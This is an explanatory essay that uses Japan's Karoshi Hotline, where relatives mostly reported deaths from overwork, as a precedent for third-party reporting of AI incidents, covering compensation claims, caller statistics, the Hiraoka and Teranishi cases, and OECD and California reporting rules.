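# Family members as reporters of harm: Japan's Karoshi Hotline and AI incident reporting

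## Death from overwork in Japan and the reporting of AI incidents

Karoshi is the Japanese word for death from overwork, chiefly by stroke or heart failure. In 1988 Japanese lawyers opened the Karoshi Hotline, a free telephone consultation for people who believed that work had killed or disabled someone. Most of the callers were workers' wives and other relatives. Relatives can be in a similar position with artificial intelligence. Someone harmed after using a chatbot, for example, may be dead, ill or convinced that nothing is wrong, and the company behind the chatbot holds most of the records. Governments and international bodies have begun to set up ways of reporting such events. The Japanese families' calls are a precedent for reports by people who saw the harm at home but little of what caused it.

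### What karoshi means

The term karoshi goes back to Tetsunojo Uehata, a specialist in occupational medicine. According to *Prevention and future issues of karoshi and suicide by overwork in Japan* (Yukawa, Shimanuki and Eguchi, 2024), Uehata described 17 cases from different occupations to the Japan Society for Occupational Health in 1978, and a report on 52 cases followed in 1982. The cases were strokes and heart attacks.

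In Uehata's fuller definition, which North quotes in *Karōshi Activism and Recent Trends in Japanese Civil Society*, high blood pressure or hardening of the arteries gets worse and causes a stroke, acute heart failure or a heart attack that kills the worker or leaves a permanent disability. So the worker may well have already had a condition that the job aggravated.

It is hard to prove that overwork caused any single death, because plenty of people who work ordinary hours die of strokes, and a stroke looks much the same whatever caused it. The link is clearer across whole populations. Yukawa and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate by the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization that working 55 or more hours a week kills 745,000 people a year through stroke and heart disease. But an employer can still answer that the worker who died was already unwell. In the first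 case that came through the hotline, according to North, the company attributed the death to "personal infirmity".

After Japan's economic bubble collapsed at the start of the 1990s, the hotline's lawyers heard from more and more families who had lost someone to suicide after months of overwork or stress. The lawyers held a telephone consultation on suicide in October 1997, and the Labour Ministry issued its first criteria for such cases in 1999. In March 2000 the Supreme Court held the advertising company Dentsu responsible for the suicide of an employee in his twenties, accepting that long hours had led to depression and depression to suicide.

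Japanese law now defines karoshi as death from brain or heart disease due to an excessive load at work, or suicide from a mental disorder due to severe psychological strain at work. *過労死をなくす* (2024), a collection on prevention from the trade-union research institute Rengo Soken, reproduces this definition from the 2014 law on karoshi. The law also deals with people who survive these illnesses.

### How a compensation claim works

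Most families who called the hotline needed to claim workers' compensation insurance. The government runs the scheme, employers pay the premiums, and almost all workers in Japan are covered, as the lawyers Totsuka and Ueyanagi explained in *Prevention of Death from Overwork and Remedies for Its Victims* (1991).

The injured or sick worker files the claim, but if the worker has died, the next of kin must file it. A union may support the family but cannot file without them. The claim goes to the government's Labour Standards Office for the employer's area, which investigates and decides whether work caused the death. A decision in the family's favour is called recognition. According to North, recognition in the 1990s brought a pension based on the worker's average daily wage over the last ninety days, a single payment of 3 million yen, and 600,000 yen for the funeral.

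The claimant has to show that work caused the injury or illness. This is easy after a fall from scaffolding, and the money comes quickly, but after a stroke it could take years, partly because of the ministry's test. Under the 1987 formula, as Totsuka and Ueyanagi described it, the worker must have carried a clearly heavier load than usual in the week before the collapse. An internal manual, which the public could not see, ruled out the claim if the worker had taken one day off that week, even if they had worked double hours on the other six days. In the 1989 fiscal year, families and workers filed 777 claims for brain and heart disease. The authorities accepted 110, of which 80 were for disease brought on by a physical accident, such as a blow to the head, and 30 were for karoshi in the ordinary sense.

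A family whose claim was rejected could appeal to a regional bureau, then to a central board in Tokyo, and then sue. At the first stage, the office decided on documents alone, and the family had no right to see them. North writes that the family could read the company's evidence and speak on its own behalf only at the third stage, before the Tokyo board. In 1996, a Supreme Court ruling let families go to court without waiting for the board's decision.

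Claims today still pass through a local decision, two levels of review and then the courts. Yukawa and colleagues describe more opportunities for the family than North found: a lawyer can sit in on the claimant's interview, press the officer to investigate particular points, and ask for the investigation file once the decision is final. The opinion of the worker's own doctor matters a good deal, and some claims fail because the doctor does not know the criteria. A family may file without a lawyer, but Yukawa and colleagues, one of whom is a hotline lawyer, think few should.

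A dead worker cannot file a claim, so the official number of karoshi deaths is in effect a count of claims that relatives brought and won. For 2022 it was 54 deaths from brain and heart disease, along with 67 suicides and attempted suicides. Totsuka and Ueyanagi put the real toll around 1990 at more than 10,000 deaths a year from heart and brain disease alone. That is a campaigners' estimate and may be far too high, but the official figure is too low, because it omits deaths for which no relative filed a claim.

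### How the hotline began

In April 1988 a small newspaper article announced that labour lawyers in the Osaka and Kobe area would give free legal advice by telephone on deaths from overwork. They called the service "Karoshi 110", after Japan's police emergency number. Satoru Hiraoka, a 48-year-old section chief in a ball-bearing factory, had collapsed and died at home that February. His family read the article, and his widow called the hotline. The lawyers took on her compensation claim, the first to come from the hotline, without charging a fee.

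Official histories date the hotline's start to June 1988, two months after the April date, when volunteer lawyers held the first national consultation at eight locations. On 2 October the lawyers formed a national body, usually known in English as the National Defense Counsel for Victims of Karoshi. The April and June dates are compatible if the Osaka group opened its own line in April and lawyers across the country first took calls together in June.

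Lawyers staffed the hotline with some help from others. Hiroshi Kawahito, the national body's secretary-general, wrote a column for *過労死等防止対策推進法の制定*, a white-paper chapter by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare on the making of the 2014 law. Kawahito recalls that lawyers, doctors and other specialists in occupational disease set up the line together, and that far more people called than they had expected. Repeated coverage in newspapers and on television made karoshi a household word. By 2000, according to The Japan Times' *Aid given on work related death* (2000), the lawyers on the line dealt with medical and labour law and specialised in compensation for work-related deaths, illnesses and suicides.

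North traces the combination of hotline, free legal help, volunteer support group and long lawsuit back to the groups that formed around the trials of student protesters in the 1960s. Callers got legal advice and a way into the claims procedure just described. A lawyer heard the caller's story, usually over several conversations, and worked out whether to file for compensation, negotiate with the employer or sue. The lawyers had no official power over employers, so a company could refuse when they asked for its time cards.

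The hotline still operates. According to the KAROSHI Hotline National Network's *Activities* page, the network offers consultations by telephone or in person, but not by e-mail, and its lawyers have held nearly 40 national phone-in sessions since 1988. In Rengo's *働き方の“いま”と“これから”を考える* (2026), a trade-union magazine interview, the head of the national association of karoshi families said that compensation claims rise every year and had reached a record the year before.

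### What counts as an AI incident

The nearest thing to a standard definition comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give it in full. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

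- injury to people or damage to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

If the harm has not happened but plausibly could, the OECD's term is an AI hazard.

The words "use" and "indirectly" in the definition are important for families. Because the definition includes "use", a chatbot that works exactly as its maker intended can still be part of an incident. "Indirectly" covers cases where the AI system was one cause among several, which is probably usual when a person's mental health breaks down. The four categories do not mention psychological harm by name, but the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a plain-language guide to the definitions, includes it among the types of harm and notes that it is harder to measure than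 physical injury.

This is a much lower bar than the one Hiraoka's widow faced, since she had to prove that work caused his death before she received anything. Under the OECD's proposed format, the person who reports an incident chooses from a list how the AI system was involved (direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and so on) and attaches supporting material. Someone else may or may not find out later whether the choice was right.

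### Reports that providers must make and reports that anyone may make

The law requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or offer them to the public, to report some incidents. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. In the European Union, a comparable duty applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems in fields such as employment and education. The EU has postponed its rules for these systems until December 2027 at the earliest, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

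Providers' reports are useful because only the provider can see the system's internals: which version of the model was running, what hidden instructions it had, what it had stored about the user, whether any safety flag went off, and what the server logs contain. But the duty to report begins when the provider discovers an incident, and a provider may never learn what happened to a user after the conversation ended. The legal definition of an incident can also be narrow. California's mostly covers stolen models, loss of control, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so it would not normally include the death of one person after months of talking to a chatbot.

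Other reports are open to anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists users, victims and "others with knowledge of incidents" beside companies as possible sources. Perset and colleagues likewise want a common framework to let anyone report, provided the reports meet certain standards of quality. Their format has 29 fields, of which seven are compulsory, and a relative could fill in all seven:

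- a title
- a description
- the AI system's link to the incident
- the reporter's identity and relation to the event
- supporting material
- the severity
- the type of harm

The format makes the name and version of the AI system optional. People who are neither users nor victims can tick an option for those with "partial or substantial knowledge" of what happened. A wife who watched her husband stop sleeping would tick that option. She would be a third-party reporter, someone who reports harm to another person and is not the organisation responsible.

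Submitting a report does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Under the California law, the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public. Public databases do not replace an official review. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) draws on a monitor that the organisation builds from news coverage, so it would miss a death that no journalist wrote about. The independent AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and it added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). An entry there puts an event on the public record but does not oblige the provider to open its logs.

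The question is whether a relative's report can get someone with the power to demand the provider's records to investigate when the person harmed is silent. Japan's hotline never had that power, but it led families to a Labour Standards Office, where the next of kin, as claimants, had a right to a decision and could appeal if it went against them. A relative who reports an AI incident to California has no such rights, and the state office that receives the report may leave it unread.

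## Who called the Karoshi Hotline, and why workers mostly did not

The hotline's lawyers recorded who called. Between 1988 and 1999, nearly half of the callers were wives, and only about a fifth were workers. Workers' deaths explain a good part of this difference, but not all of it, because many of the calls were about people who were still alive.

### The callers from 1988 to 1999

The Karoshi Hotline gives this breakdown on its results page:

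| Caller | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wives | 2,321 | 47.0% |
| Other relatives, including husbands | 1,099 | 22.3% |
| Workers | 961 | 19.5% |
| Labour unions | 64 | 1.3% |
| Others and unknown | 491 | 9.9% |
| Total | 4,936 | 100% |

Relatives made 3,420 of the calls, or 69%. The "wives" category includes widows, and the page has no separate figure for them. Totsuka and Ueyanagi wrote in 1991 that the hotline had taken some 2,500 calls in its first three years, mostly from widows. That is about half of all the calls in the table, which runs to 1999.

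The hotline took 5,304 consultations in the same period. Of these, 3,501 were about workers' compensation, including 2,336 that involved a death. Another 1,435 were about preventing karoshi or about overwork in general, and 368 were about other matters. The compensation and prevention calls add up to 4,936, the total in the caller table, so the table must leave out the 368 others.

Most of the compensation calls, 3,205, concerned men. Another 176 concerned women, and the lawyers did not record the sex in 120. Some widowers may have chosen not to call. According to the news agency Inter Press Service, a husband who suspected that overwork had killed his wife was reluctant to claim compensation, because it would look as if he had neglected his duty to her.

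The page has some copying errors. It lists 740 cases of subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), or 15.0%, but those are the figures for people in their thirties, from another part of the page. Subtracting the other causes from the total leaves 488 cases. The page also gives 334 as the total for three sessions between 2001 and 2003, but only one adds up to that. The totals below for later sessions are sums of their parts. The caller table above doesn't have these errors.

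### Calls about people who were still alive

The page does not show which callers rang about a death, but its totals give a minimum for the relatives who rang about someone living. If each consultation had one caller, as the matching totals suggest, and relatives made all 2,336 calls about a death, then 3,420 − 2,336 = 1,084 of relatives' calls were about living people. Workers made at most 961. The relatives' figure would be higher if unions, friends or colleagues made some of the calls about deaths.

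So even when the affected person was alive, a relative was more likely to call than the worker was. But many of the 1,165 compensation consultations that did not involve a death must have been about people who had survived a stroke or a heart attack, and some of those people may have been unable to speak. All 1,084 of the relatives' calls could have been among those 1,165 consultations, so we cannot tell from the totals whether any relative called for a worker who was well enough to call.

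Japan Press Service's *Karoshi (death from overwork) hotline* describes a national session on 19 June 2004, when many people called because they were worried about a husband or son. One caller asked what to do about a relative who managed staff at a distribution company. He left home at six in the morning, came back after midnight every day and looked pale. Another caller feared that a laboratory employee who worked into the early hours would die from overwork. Both men were apparently still going to work, so they could have called themselves, but did not. Nobody knows how many such calls there were before 2000.

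The service itself also affected who called. *Suicide Surge Triggered by Overwork in Japan* (Kawahito, 2001) described its major purpose as advising the families of the dead on compensation. A worker who was only tired may not have thought that a hotline named after death from overwork was meant for him. A joint session that the hotline's lawyers ran with another lawyers' group in November 2003, mainly on forced overtime, drew different callers. *Telephone counseling finds increasing mental depression* (Japan Press Service) counted 304 of them, with 247 cases of overtime and 57 of deaths and accidents. The overtime complaints came mostly from men in their twenties and thirties.

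### Why workers kept quiet

The most obvious reason is that a worker who complained could lose his job. An employer could order overtime up to a limit agreed with the union or with a representative of most of the staff. Totsuka and Ueyanagi put the usual limit at 60 to 100 hours a month. The electronics company Hitachi dismissed a worker who refused such an order, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the dismissal in 1986. After another Hitachi worker reported 67 hours of unpaid overtime to the local Labour Standards Office, the company took his work away.

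Workers also faced less drastic penalties. In the Los Angeles Times' *When Life on the Job Is Literally Killing You*, Hideaki Omori, a Tokyo lawyer who specialised in karoshi cases, explained that a worker who refused overtime, took a holiday or called in sick could lose a promotion and the goodwill of colleagues. Admitting to an illness was also risky. Satoru Hiraoka, the factory section chief whose widow brought the hotline its first claim, had heart disease and did not complain about his hours. His widow told North that the company would have told him he could leave.

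Unions might have spoken up for workers who were afraid to, but they made only 64 of the 4,936 calls. Ibuko Mabuchi Canlas, who organised a support group for families after her husband's death, told the Los Angeles Times that management had co-opted the unions, which pressed for higher wages but did not challenge long hours. Unions had often signed the agreements that made overtime compulsory. Hiraoka's union refused to support his widow's claim because the company would not support it. North notes, however, that unions played prominent roles in some karoshi cases.

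Canlas also blamed loyalty, since in her view Japanese workers were devoted to their companies and could not say no. Hiraoka's widow said he was proud of his work and felt responsible for the people under him, but she blamed his long hours on a manager who exploited someone who did not complain. When his family urged him to take time off, he answered that the factory did not have enough workers, or that it would call him in anyway. The first answer suggests some loyalty, though perhaps more to his colleagues than to the firm, and the second sounds more like resignation.

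The evidence on physical overwork mostly suggests that exhausted workers knew something was wrong. Totsuka and Ueyanagi cite a 1989 survey of major companies in which 46% of section chiefs and 66% of department chiefs thought they would die from overwork. In his diary, Toshitsugu Yagi, an advertising executive who died of a heart attack at 43, had compared workers like himself to slaves. Sakae Iwata, a 23-year-old bank clerk, complained that stress was going to kill her before she died of an asthma attack.

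Mental illness was harder to recognise and to admit. According to Kawahito, only 21% of the people whose suicides were reported to the hotline had seen a psychiatrist or gone to a hospital beforehand. He attributed this to the stigma of psychiatric treatment and ignorance about mental disorders. Stigma may lead a worker to hide a depression he knows about. Ignorance may lead a worker to mistake depression for weakness or ordinary tiredness, but the 21% figure does not show how common either problem was.

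The hotline's hours may also have kept workers from calling. It now takes calls on weekdays between ten and five, with an hour's break for lunch, and it has held most of its national sessions on Saturdays. A worker with hours long enough to need the service is quite likely to be at work at those times. Two of the men who called for themselves in November 2003 were off work with depression. One of them, a 36-year-old in telecommunications, had worked 500 hours a month for two years and wanted help getting recognition.

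Relatives had their own reasons to keep quiet. North found that families feared the stigma of a public dispute would hurt their reputations, and that many did not know they could claim. Omori mentioned that some families had another member at the same company and worried about a backlash against that person. The 3,420 calls came from relatives who overcame these obstacles, and there is no way to tell how many others never called.

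### What a wife could see

A wife knew when her husband left the house and when he came back. This mattered because hours were the main thing in dispute, and many employers refused to disclose them. She also saw how he spent his little time at home. Hiraoka's family remembered that he came in late, ate alone and fell asleep in his chair at the dinner table, too tired to get to bed. After night shifts his legs felt heavy, and he could not climb the stairs or change his clothes. In his last two days he had trouble talking.

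The Iwatas also saw their daughter, who was working until ten every night, lose weight and struggle more and more to breathe. Kawahito's list of suicide cases includes a manager in his forties who completely lost his appetite and another who took business calls at home and never had time to relax.

Relatives mostly notice changes at home, such as when someone stops eating, talking or climbing the stairs. A company doctor who examines a worker once a year could easily miss these changes, and colleagues might too if they were all equally tired. But the signs, including pallor, weight loss and poor sleep, all have many other causes. Most of these accounts also come from people looking back after a death, when it was natural to search for warnings.

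Relatives could also misread signs at the time. Hiraoka's daughter was angry with him because he looked slovenly and did not even greet the family when he came home. She took these as bad manners, though they may well have been symptoms of exhaustion. Recognizing the problem did not always help. The wife of a manager at a telecommunications company noticed that he was depressed and consulted his boss, who opposed his seeing a doctor. The man killed himself in a rest room at the company.

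Families also saw little of the job itself. A wife could count the hours her husband was away, but she had to rely on what he told her about production targets, bullying or an unreasonable boss. Some workers had nobody at home to notice anything. One engineer in his twenties on Kawahito's list worked such long hours that he could not get home and stayed in a company-owned apartment. He killed himself in a hotel during a business trip. A telecommunications manager in his forties was on a temporary posting without his family.

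### More calls about prevention and mental illness, 2000 to 2007

From 2000 the hotline published separate results for each national session. The June sessions are the easiest to compare, because the lawyers held one every year, in about 30 of Japan's 47 prefectures. The last two columns of the table below cover only compensation calls.

| June session | All calls | Compensation | Prevention and overwork | Stroke and heart disease | Suicide and mental illness |
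|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 206 | 89 | 81 | not given | 35 (suicide only) |
| 2001 | 352 | 114 | 169 | not given | 50 (suicide only) |
| 2002 | 225 | 108 | 92 | 58 | 36 |
| 2003 | 334 | 132 | 160 | 77 | 44 |
| 2004 | 214 | 96 | 96 | 44 | 40 |
| 2005 | 302 | 126 | 121 | 27 | 73 |
| 2006 | 216 | 90 | 88 | 26 | 52 |
| 2007 | 203 | 76 | 94 | 13 | 45 |

Over the eight sessions, 44% of the calls were about prevention or overwork, up from 27% in the years to 1999. The share about compensation fell from 66% to 40%. Most of that change had happened by June 2000, when 81 callers feared they could be worked to death, The Japan Times reported. After that, the prevention share varied between 39% and 48% with no clear trend.

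The kind of illness people called about changed later and more sharply. In 2003, far more compensation calls were still about stroke and heart disease than about suicide and mental illness. Two years later the reverse was true, and by 2007 calls about mental illness and suicide outnumbered those about stroke and heart disease by 45 to 13.

Calls about suicide had begun to rise well before this. Kawahito counted 59 in the eight years from 1988 to 1995 and 390 in the five years from 1996 to 2000. He blamed the long recession, in which companies cut staff and left the same amount of work to fewer employees. Suicides across Japan did rise sharply in 1998. But the lawyers' 1997 consultation on suicide and the ministry's 1999 criteria probably account for some of the increase in calls, since families have more reason to call when they have some chance of winning.

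The way the lawyers advertised a session also seems to have affected what people called about. In November 2004 they put depression in the title, and 36 of the 58 compensation calls were about mental illness other than suicide, compared with 18 of 96 in June of that year.

Many of these later calls must have been about living people, who could in principle have made the calls themselves. The hotline's results page has no breakdown of callers after 1999, so it doesn't show whether they did.

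### Callers since 2007

The evidence on more recent callers is indirect. It comes from a note by the Tokyo association of karoshi families in a white paper by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2025). When the association began more than thirty years ago, most cases involved a wife seeking redress for her husband's death. In recent years, more of its members have been parents whose children died within a few years of starting work. The white paper also describes a talk to students by Emiko Sado, whose 31-year-old daughter died of heart failure in 2013 after working extremely long hours in a job where she could not ask for help. A parent may see less of a worker's daily life than a wife did, particularly if the son or daughter has moved out.

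Most compensation claims now involve workers who survived. Of the 1,030 claims for stroke and heart disease in fiscal 2024, 255 involved a death, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. Mental illness now accounts for most claims. There were 4,958 claims for mental illness in fiscal 2025 and 1,254 for stroke and heart disease, according to the latest white paper, as reported in *精神障害の労災請求4958件、1年で1178件増 令和8年版過労死等防止対策白書* (春夏冬, 2026).

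Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare also runs its own advice lines, and workers do call them. On 1 November 2025, the ministry took 376 consultations, of which 299 (79.5%) came from workers and 20 (5.3%) from their families. On the equivalent day in 2024, 319 of the 390 consultations came from workers and 26 from relatives.

This is almost the reverse of the hotline's figures, but the two services are not much alike. Only 16 of the 376 consultations in 2025 were mainly about long hours or overwork, and people more often asked about unpaid wages or harassment by a boss. The ministry also checks what the caller wants before it passes a suspected violation to the Labour Standards Office, and this may make calling less frightening. Workers evidently report some problems at work themselves. Relatives mattered most to the Karoshi Hotline, where the problem was often a death and the caller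 might end up in a long public dispute with the employer.

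## How a family proved a death from overwork without the company's records

Satoru Hiraoka's widow, Chieko, called the hotline in April 1988. She was sure his job had killed him, but his employer would not give her his time cards. She and her two children worked out his hours from memory and from papers at home. Thirteen months after the call, the local Labour Standards Office decided in her favour.

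### What the company and the union refused

Hiraoka had worked for the ball-bearing maker Tsubakimoto Seiko for 28 years and was in charge of about 30 people at a plant in Nara. North, who attended sessions of the later trial, describes a factory that ran around the clock with only two shifts of workers. Seven section chiefs did the work of nine, so each worked a double shift once a week. They also trained recruits, checked quality, and repaired and worked on the production line.

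When the widow asked the personnel manager why her husband had worked more than 3,500 hours a year, he admitted that Hiraoka had been doing more than one job. But once she tried to claim compensation, the company refused to give her his time cards or the other records she asked for. It treated the death as an ordinary retirement, paid out the 7 million yen in retirement money he had accumulated, and broke off contact. According to *Anti-Karoshi Activism in a Corporate-Centered Society* (Morioka, 2008), it also ordered its employees not to talk.

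The union would not help without the company's support, so Chieko Hiraoka, her daughter Tomoko, 21, and her son Shogo, 17, had to find out for themselves what her husband's working days had been like.

### The calendar

The three of them filled in his work schedule on a calendar, from 4 January to 23 February 1988, the day he died. They used his pay receipts, his personal notebook, other papers from his desk at home, and their memories of when he had left for work and come back. They then counted the days he had worked, his overtime hours and his night-shift hours. In North's account, they did this after calling the hotline, as the first step in preparing the claim, but Morioka writes that they had already begun when they found the lawyers. The lawyers helped turn the results into charts and graphs for the Labour Standards Office.

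The family could not reconstruct what he did inside the factory. On the lawyers' instructions, Chieko Hiraoka visited or telephoned each of his co-workers. One former employee described the work at the plant and Hiraoka's duties, but would not testify or be named.

The finished calendar showed no full day of rest in 51 days. Hiraoka had worked nearly half of his hours at night, including two weeks of continuous night shifts. North places those two weeks just before Hiraoka's death, but Morioka writes that he came home at 9:30 p.m. on his last day, when the night shift would already have started, so he had probably gone back to day shifts by then.

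The lack of a rest day may have mattered more than the family realised, because under the ministry's unpublished manual a single day off in the final week could have caused the claim to fail.

The family then extended the reconstruction back to February 1987. After they had filed the claim, their lawyers obtained the time cards, and North gives both sets of figures for the last year of Hiraoka's life:

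| | Family's reconstruction | Company's time cards |
|---|---|---|
| Hours at the plant | more than 4,000 | 4,038 |
| Paid hours | 3,550 | 3,663 |
| Overtime worked | not given | 1,399 |
| Overtime paid | not given | 1,015 |

The family's figure for paid hours was about 3% too low, and its figure for hours at the plant was almost exactly right. Grieving relatives could easily have exaggerated, but they did not. Still, a total for a whole year can be accurate even if many of the individual days are wrong, because the errors cancel out. The pay receipts must also have helped a good deal. The company had issued these to the employee, so the family did have some of its records.

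The time cards also show unpaid work, which North puts at roughly two hours a day, apparently by adding the gap between hours at the plant and paid hours (375 hours) to the gap between overtime worked and overtime paid (384 hours). The gaps are so similar that they probably cover mostly the same hours, which would make the figure closer to one hour a day. Neither figure includes work he did at home.

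### From the claim to recognition

Chieko Hiraoka filed her claim on 7 July 1988. A record of long hours could not by itself prove that work had killed her husband, especially since a company check-up in 1984 had found ischaemic heart disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. He was still seeing a doctor about it when he died. So she submitted the calendar along with written opinions from that doctor and a specialist in occupational medicine, who both blamed overwork for his heart problems and his death.

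North does not explain why the company released the time cards after refusing for so long. Refusing was probably harder once a government office was investigating. The office also looked at his pay receipts, his medical examinations, the company's work rules and its overtime agreement with the union.

For the next ten months Chieko Hiraoka went to the office every other month to ask about progress. By March 1989 more than 2,000 people and some 200 groups had signed her petitions, and her supporters had begun to go with her. The officer in charge was discouraging, and remarked that her husband had not worked the longest hours at the plant and that the plant was not the worst in the prefecture. If the office had compared her husband's hours with his colleagues', they might have looked fairly normal, because the whole factory was overworked.

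In the end the office compared his hours with the official ones. It recognised his death as work-related in May 1989 and gave three reasons:

- He had worked 16 hours on a holiday three days before he collapsed.
- In his last week he had worked almost twice the normal hours.
- He had worked 19 and 12 hours on a holiday and a scheduled day off, 11 and 12 days before his death.

The last of these fell outside the week that the ministry's formula covered, so the office was apparently willing to look a little further back. It also accepted that the workload could have rapidly worsened a mild heart condition. It did not mention night work or his irregular shift changes, which his widow thought had harmed him as much as the long hours.

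By this time the office had the time cards and may well have taken the dates and hours from them. The family's calendar probably mattered most earlier, when it gave the family enough to file a claim. It also gave the lawyers something to check the company's records against when they finally got those records.

### The claim that he chose to overwork

Tsubakimoto Seiko did not accept the decision. Its personnel manager told the press that seven others did the same job, and that Hiraoka had overworked "of his own volition". The insurance scheme pays if work caused the death, whoever was to blame, so recognition did not settle whether the company was at fault. The family now wanted the company to admit responsibility, and sued in Osaka District Court in May 1990. The company's lawyers offered 12 million yen to settle, but the widow turned it down because it came without an apology.

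In court the company argued that Hiraoka had chosen to work overtime because he needed the money, and that his job was supervisory and not physically hard. The argument about money may have been partly right, since Hiraoka's own parents said the plan to send Tomoko to a private music college had added to his need for overtime. But according to Morioka, his wife had offered to take a part-time job so that he could work less. Hiraoka also worked hundreds of hours without pay, which he probably wouldn't have done if he had only wanted money.

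The trial took 24 sessions over four years. The family's lawyers had to show that the company should have foreseen the harm. No ordinary worker from the factory testified for either side, and the lawyers relied on documents and on questioning the company's managers.

The shift system made it hard to argue that Hiraoka worked overtime by choice. Management automatically added four hours of overtime to the end of every shift so that the line could run without a break. The company's agreement with the union allowed 110 hours of overtime a month, but Hiraoka's pay receipts showed an average of 150 paid hours in his last three months. The Labour Standards Office had already warned the company about its shifts, and the company had done nothing.

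In the notebook he had started nine months before he died, Hiraoka wrote that working 60 hours a week or more was normal, that nobody could take paid holidays, and that he wanted the union to negotiate a 48-hour week. This is good evidence that he disliked the hours, but it doesn't quite prove that he could not have refused some of them.

The most damaging document was a secret overtime plan that Hiraoka's widow had found on his desk at home. It bore the personal seal of his immediate supervisor, which in Japan serves as a signature. When the lawyers confronted the supervisor with it, he had to admit that the plan called for 322 more hours of overtime than the union agreement allowed, not counting work on holidays. He also tried to deny knowing about Hiraoka's heart trouble, but his seal was on the copy of the medical results that he had personally given Hiraoka.

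The company would not let the court inspect the factory, which made it look as if it was hiding something. The court proposed a settlement before reaching a verdict, and both sides accepted. Tsubakimoto Seiko apologised publicly and paid the family 50 million yen, and the family dropped their other demands. Morioka, who dates the end of the case to November 1994, writes that the court ordered the apology and the payment. North's account of a settlement is more detailed and probably right. If so, the court never formally ruled that the company was responsible, though the widow got the apology she had held out for.

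Employers in other karoshi cases also argued that the worker had chosen the hours. Morioka describes the case of Yoko Murata, a nurse at a national hospital who died at 25. The hospital stated that she had averaged only 16 hours of overtime a month, and suggested that something must have been wrong with how she spent her days off. It had no official record of the disputed overtime, but her family's legal team recovered e-mails she had sent to a friend about six months before she died. In one, she wrote that she had got home at around 3 a.m., slept for about three hours and was due back at 8:30. After repeated pleas from Murata's mother, a former colleague wrote a statement for the court. The colleague explained that overtime was a daily necessity on the ward and that the head nurse never had to order anyone to stay. She added that younger nurses did not claim for the overtime because others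 would think them bad nurses.

The labour scholar Makoto Kumazawa called this "forced freewill". Workers stay late without an order because their supervisor's opinion of them affects their future pay. Morioka finds the argument convincing in many cases. But to win, families and lawyers had to portray the dead as people with no power over their own lives, and she thinks this made it harder for the movement to encourage living workers to change anything. Hiraoka does not fit that picture very well, since he had written down ideas for shortening the working week.

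### A case that took longer

Hiraoka's claim went unusually fast. North considers it atypical, and thinks the family were lucky that Hiraoka was so overworked that he brought work home. Emiko Teranishi, who later headed the national association of karoshi families, had a much harder time. She told her story in a 2024 essay for the trade-union research institute Rengo Soken.

A 49-year-old restaurant manager killed himself in February 1996. The next day the company's president and the manager's boss knelt at his bedside and apologised. When his widow later went to the company to ask what had happened, the president's attitude had changed completely, and she heard that her husband might have had personal worries. His colleagues and subordinates were angry about how the company had treated him, but after it told them to keep silent, nobody would talk about the facts. As in the Hiraoka case,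 the managers were most candid in the first few days.

She consulted a lawyer, who told her that the government had no criteria for recognising suicides as work-related, that a lawsuit would be difficult, and that she would have to prove the case herself. She had no evidence and gave up for a time. In 1997 she called the hotline. The lawyer there agreed that no criteria existed, but thought the government should recognise the death if work had caused it, and suggested that they try together.

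Gathering evidence about her husband's work took Teranishi two years, while the Hiraokas filed their claim about three months after their call. The difference was partly due to the papers on Hiraoka's desk, and probably also to the cause of death. A wife can note when her husband comes home, but to explain a suicide Teranishi also needed to know what had happened to him at the restaurant.

She filed her claim in 1999, and the ministry issued its first criteria for such cases about six months later. The Labour Standards Office recognised the death in 2001. When she asked the company to respond, it said that it had never ordered him to work long hours, and that he had worked and died of his own accord. Tsubakimoto Seiko had said almost exactly the same thing, and she sued as well.

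This time colleagues and subordinates who had left the company testified, and her lawyers and a medical specialist submitted written opinions. This evidence showed that her husband had regularly worked more than 100 hours of overtime a month. The company had set him sales targets that were very hard to meet in a recession and had given him purchasing work for other branches. The president had reprimanded him day after day and then told him he would be demoted and transferred, and he had developed depression. The Kyoto District Court found for her in March 2005 and did not reduce the damages for any fault on her husband's part. The company appealed but settled at the Osaka High Court, where it accepted all the facts and apologised directly to the family. The whole process took more than ten years.

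In both cases, the insiders who helped no longer worked for the company. They had less to lose, but Hiraoka's former colleague still insisted on anonymity.

### How lawyers gather evidence

Much of what the Hiraokas and Teranishi had to work out as they went along is now fairly standard. Yukawa and colleagues describe the steps lawyers usually follow. The lawyer first listens to the family, several times if necessary, because it is difficult to get the whole story in one meeting. The next step is to choose a procedure. Normally the family claims workers' compensation first, but if the Labour Standards Office seems likely to reject the claim, the lawyer considers negotiating with the employer or suing.

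The lawyer then tells the employer about the case and asks it to hand over records voluntarily. The list is long, and much of it did not exist in Hiraoka's day:

- employment contracts, work rules and organisation charts
- time cards, daily reports, and records of entering and leaving the building
- computer log-ins, server access records, e-mails, and call histories from work telephones
- pay slips and wage ledgers
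- results of medical examinations and stress checks, and notes of interviews with the company's doctor

The lawyer also asks for a meeting at which the employer explains the documents, and may request more after studying them.

If the employer might tamper with the evidence, the lawyer considers delaying the request for records, because asking for a record warns the employer that it matters. But the family then has to go longer without the records.

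Meanwhile, the lawyer can ask the bar association to send inquiries to other organisations. After a suicide, for example, the lawyer may use one to request the fire department's record of the emergency call-out. Lawyers can also inspect and copy investigation records and photographs from criminal cases. The family supplies medical certificates and records, and anything it has about the nature of the work.

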